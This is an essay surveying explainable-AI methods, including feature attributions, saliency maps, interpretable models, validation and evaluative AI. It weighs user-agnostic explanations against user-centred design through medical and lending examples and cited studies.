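Selvaraju and colleagues used another reference. They covered one patch at a time in 2,510 images and mapped how much the class score changed. The rank correlation with these maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's was higher, but both are low, and covering a patch has the same drawbacks as deleting pixels.

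These differences matter because a fixed standard is appealing for its ability to settle which method is better. Sarpong and Commey report that the method that scores highest on one popular measure often scores lowest on another. A high score also doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this question with 200 participants.

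### Where the user comes in

Simplicity is the only property in the table that directly represents a limit of the reader. LIME's penalty Ω restricts the number of features, but the restriction is the same for every reader. Bhatt and colleagues' entropy measure has the same problem, since it counts ten familiar features as no simpler than ten obscure ones. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but observe that the formulas in use essentially measure size.

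Herman's solution is to handle accuracy and presentation separately. A program would first produce the most accurate explanation of a given type, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and researchers would evaluate it by computation. Someone would then adapt it to the reader, perhaps by cutting the tree to 10 levels, and record how much accuracy was lost. The reader's preferences could then influence the presentation without an unnoticed change in the standard of accuracy.

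Most defenders of computed properties also accept that tasks differ. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist studying protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list without false positives, because acting on a wrong item would waste effort. The scientist can discard false positives and would rather have a long list than miss a discovery. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, likewise expect different uses to require different definitions of correctness, each with an objective measure. This position is more defensible than ranking methods the same way for everyone, but someone has to study the task before choosing the measure.

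### Separation as a way to serve different users

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend separating explanations from models so that practitioners can adapt the explanations to the reader. The designer of an interpretable model must choose one form of explanation, such as rules, and usually a maximum length, before anyone uses the model. With separate explanations, practitioners could explain the same model to a layperson with a few weighted features and to a statistician with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on each other. They could show only the evidence for a prediction to someone who wants to know what supports it, and add the evidence against it for someone looking for faults. A hospital could also replace its classifier without teaching staff to read a new kind of explanation.

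On this argument, a user-independent measure of faithfulness helps serve users because it shows how much accuracy each simplification loses. That is a good answer to the objection that such measures ignore people, but someone still has to adapt the explanations to their users. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a program could automatically choose the most faithful type of explanation, which would give the statistician and the layperson the same one.

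Researchers have mostly not used the option, either in LIME's original experiments or in most of its later variants. Recent advice also focuses on computed properties. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends four checks for RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' method of scoring pixels by covering random parts of an image. It advises researchers to report the mask settings, compare the map with those from other methods, run insertion and deletion or ROAR tests, and measure overlap with regions that experts have marked. None of these checks involves a pathologist using the map to make a diagnosis.

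## The case for designing explanations around the person who uses them

An explanation can pass every computed test and still be useless to the pathologist who receives it, because it shows something she already knew or concerns a question she didn't have. Many researchers therefore want the design of an explanation to begin with its user. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What explains an output to a person depends on what they already know, what they are asking and what they can do about it.
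2. The users of a model differ in all three.
3. A user-agnostic method gives every user the same explanation.
4. Therefore, no user-agnostic method can give every user the right explanation.

User-agnostic methods ignore the user by definition, so the dispute is about how much users differ. The case for designing explanations around the user holds only if one person's best explanation would be a poor one for someone else. Even then, it doesn't show that the algorithms have to change, since someone could pick a different method for each user, or that an explanation designed for a user would lead to better decisions.

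### How people explain things to each other

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) warned in *Explainable AI* that researchers were building explanations for themselves. They took the idea from Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for people like themselves. As a quick check, they reviewed the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI and found that 11 of the 17 papers on the topic cited no relevant social science, and only one derived its algorithm from such work. The sample was small, and they called it only illustrative. They also praised Ribeiro and colleagues, who drew on no social science for LIME but ran experiments with people.

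*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four conclusions about everyday explanations.

People usually ask contrastive questions, such as why a classifier chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu". Miller calls the alternative they have in mind the foil. Miller and colleagues give the example of a Mr Jones who opened a window because he was hot. This is a poor explanation for someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot is an equally good reason to do that.

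The foil matters just as much for a feature attribution. In the earlier loan example, an applicant with a good income and a poor credit history scores 0.5, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.6. The applicant's Shapley values depend on the baseline:

| Compared with an applicant who has | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| neither a good income nor a good credit history (0.2) | +0.3 | 0 |
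| both (0.9) | 0 | −0.4 |

Both rows are correct. But the applicant wants to know why the lender refused them instead of approving them, so they need the comparison with a successful applicant. If the programmer chose the weaker applicant as the baseline, the explanation would give credit history a score of zero, even though credit history kept the applicant from getting the loan.

People also cite only one or two causes out of many, and favour those that are unusual or that someone could have controlled. What counts as unusual depends on the listener. A radiologist expects a chest drain in a treated patient, but an engineer might find it the most important thing in the heatmap. LIME selects features by how much they affect the output, not by whether they would surprise the reader.

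People find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. This finding suggests that a lender who tells an applicant that people like them often default has not explained much unless the lender also says why those people default.

Finally, explanations are social. The explainer chooses what to say based on what they think the listener believes. Miller and colleagues quote the psychologist Denis Hilton, who pointed out that someone explains something to someone. The formula E(f, x, x₀, T) has no variable for the listener.

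These findings support the premise that explanation depends on the person, but they don't apply equally to every user. Miller concentrates on why particular things happened, whereas an engineer may want to know how a classifier behaves across an archive, which is closer to scientific explanation. The contrastive account is also disputed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that the philosopher Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and that he thinks traditional theories could handle contrastive explanations even if they were. The loan example doesn't depend on who is right, because an attribution needs a baseline either way.

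### Knowledge and needs instead of "expert" and "layperson"

Designers who tailor explanations to users need a way to describe those users. Many researchers sort them by expertise, from novice to expert, or by role. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that both schemes are too coarse. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model. The doctor uses it to decide what to prescribe, and the patient uses it to decide whether to go ahead with treatment. They need different explanations because they know different things. A scale from novice to expert would put the patient at the bottom and leave out what they know about their own symptoms.

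Suresh and colleagues instead describe three kinds of knowledge in three contexts:

| Context | Formal knowledge, from study | Instrumental knowledge, from using tools | Personal knowledge, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Familiarity with software toolkits | Tricks of the trade |
| The subject of the data | Symptoms and treatments | Experience with other medical devices | Memories of similar cases |
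| The wider social setting | Theories of how institutions treat different groups | Familiarity with virtual assistants | Values and cultural knowledge |

They describe needs separately from knowledge, at three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The second has seven objectives, such as debugging the model, justifying a decision to someone else or contesting one. The third has five tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. For instance, detecting discrimination could help an applicant contest a refusal and help a loan officer decide whether to follow the model.

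Suresh and colleagues then used these categories to classify 58 papers. Debugging and justifying decisions each appeared in 21 papers, but contesting a decision appeared in only 7, and understanding how a model uses one's own data in 6. The gap is probably larger across the field, because their review excluded papers that proposed new methods without discussing users. The results show that the categories fit the literature and reveal which users get little attention, but not that designers who use the categories produce better explanations.

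*Beyond Technocratic XAI* returns to four roles but assigns methods to them. It recommends gradient-based attributions, LIME and SHAP for developers and for validators such as auditors. It recommends counterfactual examples for validators, for operators who use a model's outputs (such as doctors), and for the people those outputs affect. By this scheme, a hospital that gives its radiologists heatmaps is giving them a tool meant for developers and validators. The paper illustrates the scheme with an imagined case but does not test it.

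### Which properties matter for which purpose

If users' purposes matter, people should value different properties of an explanation for different purposes. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this with two surveys in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. They listed 12 properties and six purposes: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting its settings, learning about a subject and auditing the model.

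In one survey, 35 experts on explainable AI each imagined one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or loan approval, and rated from 1 to 5 how important each property was for each purpose. In the other, 32 online workers with experience of investing rated the properties for an investment assistant, after an exercise that taught them what each property meant. They did not rate the properties for model improvement, a task few of them would have done.

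These are the combined average ratings for some of the properties:

| Property | Assessing what the model can do | Making a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

(Liao and colleagues call the third property "completeness", but it has nothing to do with attributions that add up to the output.)

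An auditor would therefore want a thorough explanation, even if it is less clear, while a decision-maker would want a clear one that shows how certain the model is. A clear explanation need not be short. For making a decision, compactness had the lowest average rating of the 12 properties, at 3.09. The experts' relative ratings varied significantly with the purpose but not with the application. If that holds up, a designer could reuse what works for decisions about loans when explaining a diagnosis. But there were only about seven experts per application, too few to rule out differences between applications.

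Faithfulness had the highest average across all purposes, which supports the researchers who want to measure it by one fixed standard. Translucence, Liao and colleagues' term for whether an explanation makes its limits clear, was close behind. The methods described so far do badly on this. For example, a LIME score doesn't come with a warning that a different kernel width would have changed it.

Experts and users disagreed most clearly about personalisation, which experts rated at 3.14 overall and the online workers at 3.88. This fits the complaint that researchers design for themselves, though the two groups may have understood the word differently. All of these results are opinions about imagined situations, and people may say they want to know how certain a model is but then ignore that information.

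### What researchers test and what practitioners struggle with

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field should clarify what explanations are for before it invents more of them. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model answer 20 questions about what each paper claimed:

| The paper claims to | Share of papers |
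|---|---|
| propose a new method | 77% |
| test faithfulness | 56% |
| propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| include a study with users | 11% |
| define its goal formally | 11% |

The figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The figures also describe the whole field, since only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanations. The 11% is much higher than the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found, but they searched a far larger and more varied set of papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Even so, in the venues that publish most new algorithms, about five papers test faithfulness for every one that studies users.

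They also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods in a recent project. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques. The most common reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to implement (52.9%) and popular (47.1%). Only 23.5% mentioned an interface that suited the end user.

Fifteen respondents (44.1%) did not know how to check whether an explanation was good, and the same number struggled to understand the results or explain them to end users. These were the two most common difficulties, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their existing work. Almost a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of this group assumed they were right because the explanations matched expectations.

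Nevertheless, 15 respondents said the methods had helped significantly, 11 said moderately, and only one said they had not helped at all. This could be because many of them were specialists explaining models to other specialists. Of the respondents, 70.6% worked in academia, and 61.8% had produced explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, while 29.4% had produced them for non-experts. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) similarly describes attributions and examples as helping experts debug models but often failing everyday users, who need explanations they can understand and act on. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that practitioners sometimes like explanations they misunderstand.

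Using simpler models may not make it easier to communicate with users. The survey also included nine people who used only interpretable models, and three of them reported the same trouble with end users. Nine people are too few for a comparison, but the trouble these three reported was not about faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want explanations to take account of the user's role and support a specific action. In their example, a saliency map correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram, but a radiologist who had already seen the lesion learns nothing from the map about risk factors or what to do next. A developer who sees a fault in the model can change it, but a doctor usually has no authority to retrain it and needs some other way to respond.

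### Twelve kinds of information and sixty actions

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked potential users what they would do with an explanation. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock-up of the system and said what they would want to know and what they would do next.

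The researchers catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions from the transcripts. Thirteen of the actions involve the system, such as requesting more information, and 17 happen outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist. The other 30 are mental, such as thinking of alternative treatments or deciding how much to trust the output.

Only two of the 12 kinds of information resemble what post-hoc methods produce: how the model's variables relate to its output, and how a different input would change the result. The others include who built the system, what data they used, what colleagues decided in similar cases and how to get help. One doctor would take a pain specialist's rejection of a recommended drug more seriously than a junior doctor's. Another wanted to see what each drug would cost the patient. Participants most often mentioned references to sources they already trusted, such as medical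 research and clinical guidelines.

No program could work out most of this from the model, the input, the baseline and the training set. If these participants are typical, designing for users involves much more than adjusting an attribution to suit them. However, the mock-up contained a search bar linked to research papers and guidelines, which may explain why people mentioned references so often. The participants also described what they would do but did not have to do it. Mansi and colleagues call the study formative, and its most useful result is a list of expectations that designers can test. For example, a designer who expects a heatmap to make doctors seek a second opinion can check whether they do.

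### Do the differences between users matter?

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, question whether designers need to consider differences between users. They asked 149 online participants to review comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with LIME's ten most important words highlighted in each comment. They recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits, then looked for links with engagement, trust and understanding. Only age and openness to experience were related to how well people actually understood the system. They conclude that research on fitting explanations to fine-grained personal traits may be a distraction.

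This is good evidence against giving extroverts and introverts different explanations, but it hardly bears on whether a radiologist and an engineer need different ones. Everyone in the study had the same task and the same kind of explanation, and the task needed no special knowledge. Together with Liao and colleagues' surveys, the study suggests that designers should start with what the user is trying to do and pay less attention to personality.

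### Leaving the adaptation to an interface

Defenders of user-agnostic methods can reply with a version of Herman's proposal to separate accuracy from presentation. They would have the algorithm produce one accurate explanation and an interface adapt it, for example by translating technical terms for a doctor or taking follow-up questions. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) observes that a faithful explanation may be unable to adapt to its user or invite further questions, and proposes conversation as the remedy. *Explanation Navigator* points out that people often can't tell how far they may generalise from an explanation, and uses conversation to correct overgeneralisations.

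An interface of this kind could solve many of the problems that practitioners report. But it can only rearrange what the algorithm has computed. If the loan explanation used the weaker applicant as its baseline, rewording it wouldn't turn a score of 0 for credit history into −0.4. Similarly, Grad-CAM discards the evidence against a diagnosis, so a radiologist can't recover it by asking questions about the map.

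The interface could instead run a new computation for each question, with a different baseline or method. That would answer the applicant, but the system as a whole would no longer be user-agnostic, because the user's question would determine what it computed. The formula could stay the same, since the argument from user needs requires only that someone or something supply it with the right question. Many systems leave the choice of question to a programmer who has never met the user.

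### The cost of finding out what users need

Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because such studies are slow and expensive. The expense depends on the users. Nimmo and colleagues paid participants £4.50 each, or about £670 in total, but studies with doctors cost far more per person, and a hospital can't spare many radiologists for them.

The number of different kinds of users is a harder problem. Suresh and colleagues' framework has nine combinations of knowledge and context, seven objectives and five tasks. Even if each person had only one of each, that would make 315 combinations, too many to study separately for every new method. Liao and colleagues' six purposes are more manageable, but a doctor and a patient who are both making a decision fall under the same purpose.

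Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest testing with people whether a computed score is valid for a particular task. If more stable explanations helped auditors, for example, researchers could measure stability when developing later methods for auditors and run fewer new studies. They would still have to check the score separately for radiologists. Miller and colleagues also accept testing early-stage methods without people. The cost of studies with people is therefore a good reason to share results between similar tasks, but not to assume that one score will work for every task.

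### When fitting the user becomes persuasion

A more serious worry is that an explanation designed to suit people may do no more than gain their acceptance. Miller and colleagues report that people judge explanations more by their usefulness and relevance than by how likely the stated cause is to be true, and that they often prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one. They suggest that simpler explanations, which people are more likely to accept, may be more useful when the main aim is to establish trust. A lender could follow this advice to reduce complaints from applicants without telling them anything useful.

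Suresh and colleagues left persuasion out of their framework because it is a company's goal rather than a user's need. Trust is harder to classify. It was the most common need, appearing in 26 of their 58 papers, and 58.8% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents wanted their explanations to increase it. A doctor in Mansi and colleagues' study said that seeing the model's variables would make them trust the system more, and the catalogue counts trusting the system more as an action whether or not the system deserves it.

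The problem could also arise even if nobody intends to deceive. A program trained on a radiologist's ratings of heatmaps might learn to highlight the lung, where she expects the evidence to be, even when the classifier relied on a chest drain.

Designers can reduce this risk by adapting the question an explanation answers, its length and its vocabulary to the user, while keeping the same standard of accuracy. They can also judge explanations by whether users reject the model's wrong outputs, rather than by how satisfied users are. Users seem to want more than reassurance. The people Liao and colleagues surveyed gave some of their highest ratings to information about the model's uncertainty and the explanation's limits, which a company trying to persuade them would have the least reason to include.

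## The case for replacing post-hoc explanations

Some researchers would rather stop using post-hoc explanations for important decisions than adapt them to each user. They propose three replacements: models simple enough to read, thorough testing of a model's results, and software that gives evidence about the user's own hypotheses.

### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that any post-hoc explanation of a black box (a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret) must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. In court, an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one defendant in ten, and the judge can't tell which one.

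An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produced them. Models that predict rearrest usually rely on age and criminal history, not race. But both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well using race. Rudin thinks ProPublica journalists made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. They fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on it.

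This argument works best against explanations that imitate the model, as LIME's do. It doesn't show that every post-hoc explanation is false. In the earlier loan example, the Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.25 are exactly correct by their own definition but incomplete, because nobody could reconstruct the model from them. Rudin also objects to incompleteness, giving the example of a husky photo whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same.

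Rudin's alternative depends on simple models being accurate enough. In data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, was about as accurate as Rudin's three-rule model, which predicts an arrest within two years if a person

- is 18 to 20 and male,
- is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

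(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, for example, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of containing one, 73% of questionnaires will have at least one. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they ignore the seriousness of the current charge, and can take it into account. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

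Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist in many fields because a limited dataset often permits many different models of similar accuracy, which together are called a Rashomon set. The larger this set, the more likely it is to include a simple model, which is a good reason to look for one but doesn't guarantee finding it. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that intrinsically explainable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

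Rudin's proposed rule largely avoids this objection. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The user still matters under both versions, because Rudin accepts that what counts as interpretable varies by field and that defining it takes expertise in that field.

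### An interpretable network for eye disease

Rules about individual pixels would make no sense to anyone, so an interpretable image model needs a different design. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used a network called a sparse BagNet to detect early diabetic retinopathy. It splits a photograph of the retina into N overlapping patches, each 33 pixels wide, and computes

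score = (1/N) Σ a_p,

where a_p is the evidence for disease in patch p and depends on that patch alone. During training, a penalty on the size of these values pushes most of them towards zero. The resulting map is part of the network's own calculation, so it shows exactly how much each patch contributed. It doesn't show how the network arrived at a patch's value.

The BagNet was 90.6% accurate on the main test set, compared with 91.4% for a standard network, ResNet-50. Djoumessi and colleagues call this comparable, but the BagNet detected only 70.9% of the diseased eyes while ResNet-50 detected 76.5%, a difference that matters in screening. On ten other image collections, each network was more accurate on five. The regions the BagNet marked contained a lesion 94% of the time, compared with 66% for regions chosen by applying guided backpropagation to ResNet-50.

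Six ophthalmologists then graded 60 images in each of three conditions:

| What they saw | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild disease | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Image, prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| All of these plus evidence regions | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

The prediction accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. The regions added little overall, and their larger effect on mild disease could be due to chance (p = 0.13). They clearly helped the doctors work faster, by about a quarter. The researchers had chosen the images so that the network was right on 75% of them. A doctor who always agreed with it would therefore have been almost as accurate as these doctors were with its help.

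Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the study. More importantly, none of them graded images with a post-hoc heatmap, so the study can't show that evidence from inside the model helps doctors more than a post-hoc heatmap does. The model's design also suits early retinopathy unusually well because the lesions are tiny. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that it may explain advanced disease poorly, since lesions can cover much of the retina at that stage.

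### Validation instead of explanations

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) reports that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 against clinicians using post-hoc explanations to justify relying on individual outputs. A heatmap shows a location but not which feature there the model used, so clinicians have to fill this "interpretability gap" themselves, and will probably assume that the model used the feature they would have used.

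Ghassemi and colleagues would instead validate a system on as many different populations as possible, checking that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not lose out. They point out that doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs work.

The chest drain example only partly supports this proposal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the fault without any explanation method, but the classifier's good overall score had hidden it, so validation works only if someone knows which groups to compare. Explanations can help identify those groups, as Grad-CAM's heatmaps did when they highlighted faces and hair in images of doctors and nurses. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations help engineers develop systems, but they object to giving them to radiologists.

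A radiologist could instead be told when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi argued that doctors need this information. Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors from a transparent model than from a black box. If that result holds generally, it is a problem for Rudin's proposal too.

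Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that validation and explanation are not alternatives, and that explanations could help researchers reject implausible models before an expensive trial. They also question the comparison with drugs, arguing that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. They think the interpretability gap mainly affects images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself, whereas a doctor knows what it means when an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level.

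Holm adds that patients need reasons. If a validated system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed, its accuracy alone gives her doctor little to discuss with her. This is a strong argument for giving patients reasons, but a weaker one for post-hoc explanations. A feature attribution could show which of her test results raised the recommendation's score, but not why the operation would be better for her than the alternatives.

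The most direct defence is *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by the philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025). They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but deny that this makes them useless. They argue that doctors trust colleagues whose stated reasons may differ from their actual ones, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite experiments in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs, and one in which heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy. To reduce over-reliance, they suggest making doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before seeing the system's output.

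They are right that an approximation can be useful, but their comparisons leave out what makes the approximations safe to use. Physicists know that the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure, and a doctor can question a colleague whose reasons sound odd. Someone looking at a heatmap usually doesn't know when it fails and can't question it. Holm similarly argues that explanations of models still have to meet the standards of validated scientific models.

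### Evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem starts with the recommendation, before any explanation is given. He imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Current systems resemble Bluster, and Miller argues that people tend either to fixate on the recommendation or to ignore it. An interpretable model doesn't solve this, because users can see how it reached its recommendation but still have to assess the alternatives on their own.

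Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, would work like Prudence. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system rules out four as unlikely but doesn't indicate which of the remaining three is most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists evidence for it, such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and evidence against it, such as its asymmetric shape and itchiness. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma.

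One way to compute such evidence is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is

log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ].

Suppose that 30% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 10% of the alternatives. Bleeding then has a weight of log 3, about 1.1, in favour of carcinoma. If 20% of the carcinomas are asymmetric, compared with 40% of the alternatives, asymmetry has a weight of log 0.5, about −0.7. If the two findings are independent given the diagnosis, their weights can be added, and the total of 0.4 is weak support for carcinoma.

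The user's hypothesis is now an input, so the explanation becomes E(f, x, x₀, T, h). A radiologist who suspects emphysema would get different evidence from one who suspects a collapsed lung, even for the same X-ray and classifier. The evidence can still be wrong. If the classifier relies on chest drains, a drain may appear as evidence for a collapsed lung.

At one of Miller's talks, all but three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence, but people may choose differently when they have to do the extra work. Miller acknowledges that his approach takes more mental effort and does not suit quick or frequent decisions, and that users may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. The approach has some experimental support. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues found that people given weights of evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on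 the system than people given recommendations or explanations alone, though they were slightly more likely to reject good advice than people given recommendations. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the method to skin cancer images.

### Nine infants in Norway

A case from a Norwegian hospital suggests why clinicians might want to test a prediction themselves. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes an 18-month study of developers whose network estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to ask how the network worked, but when they asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers showed them only the risk score and waited for questions.

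The second infant's score was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the score was based on. Later, the developers watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same signs. This gave the developers the idea of graphing the predicted risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the parts with high scores. For the third infant, the clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing on its own.

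The network and the clinicians disagreed seriously only about the eighth infant. The network put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. The clinicians watched the video again and did a further movement assessment, on which the infant scored poorly. They kept their conclusion but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues see the graph as an example of evaluative AI. It fits that description only partly, because the clinicians still received a single risk score and no evidence about other diagnoses. The graph is also user-agnostic, since it shows the same numbers to every user. The developers had to watch users to find out which numbers to plot, but they didn't need an algorithm that took the user into account.

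The study is weak evidence because it covered only nine infants and three clinicians at one hospital. The developers showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, and the study reports whether the clinicians trusted the network but not whether its predictions were correct. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so there is a 39% chance that none of the nine had it. Two of the authors were also informants, and one may profit if the system is sold.

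The clinicians' trust may also have been misplaced. Sporsem and colleagues warn that people who recognise a sign in a high-risk clip may assume that the network reasons as they do. The case shows that clinicians don't always want to know how a model works inside, but it doesn't show what most of them want. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* offers better evidence on that from a study of 112 clinicians and developers. Developers cared most about whether a model was interpretable, and clinicians about whether its output was clinically plausible.

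### Which replacements work for large neural networks

Rule lists suit tables with meaningful columns, but they can't replace a network that processes images or free text. Designers can give an image network an interpretable final step, such as patch scores or comparisons with prototypes, but they have to train the network with it, so a hospital can't add one to a classifier it has already bought. Scoring separate pieces and adding up the scores would also work badly for language, where "no" at the start of a sentence can reverse the meaning of "pneumothorax" at the end. None of the designs that Rudin describes could directly replace a large language model.

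Testers can validate any network, because they need only its inputs and outputs. A language model that people use for many purposes is harder to validate, because a trial covers only some of those uses and a new version may behave differently.

Evaluative AI requires a set of hypotheses and a way to compute evidence for each. This is feasible for a classifier with seven possible diagnoses. A language model can write arguments for and against almost anything, but those arguments may not reflect what drives its answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that persuasive rationales can increase trust without helping clinicians spot errors. The paper cites a review of safeguards for language models that favours tying answers to identified sources, displaying uncertainty and defining when to refer a case to a person. A doctor can check a cited source without knowing how the model works.

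## Whether the explanations describe the model correctly

The main defence of user-agnostic explanations is that an accurate account of a model is useful to any reader, so it fails if the explanations are inaccurate. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as maps that stay the same when they should change and methods that contradict each other.

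### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that shows what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, because shuffling removes any real relation between image and label. For example, if heatmaps of CT scans looked the same when a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses as when it was trained on the real ones, they could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

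Scrambling the weights had these effects:

| Method | Effect on the maps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Looked similar, but the signs no longer matched |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changed |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear because, by one measure of structural similarity, its maps for a large photo classifier stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed. Guided Grad-CAM failed even though people did well with its maps in both of Selvaraju and colleagues' experiments.

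The maps that barely changed look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may assume that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph.

Integrated Gradients has a related problem. With a black baseline, the method multiplies gradients by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. The bird remained visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized many layers. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A program that displays absolute values therefore hides the signs, which depended on the network's training.

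### Objections to the scrambling tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the failures come from the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map that highlights the digit could be right for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks with known correct maps. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random, but only the espresso when the network had learned the task. Although guided backpropagation had failed earlier, it did as well as plain gradients on this task.

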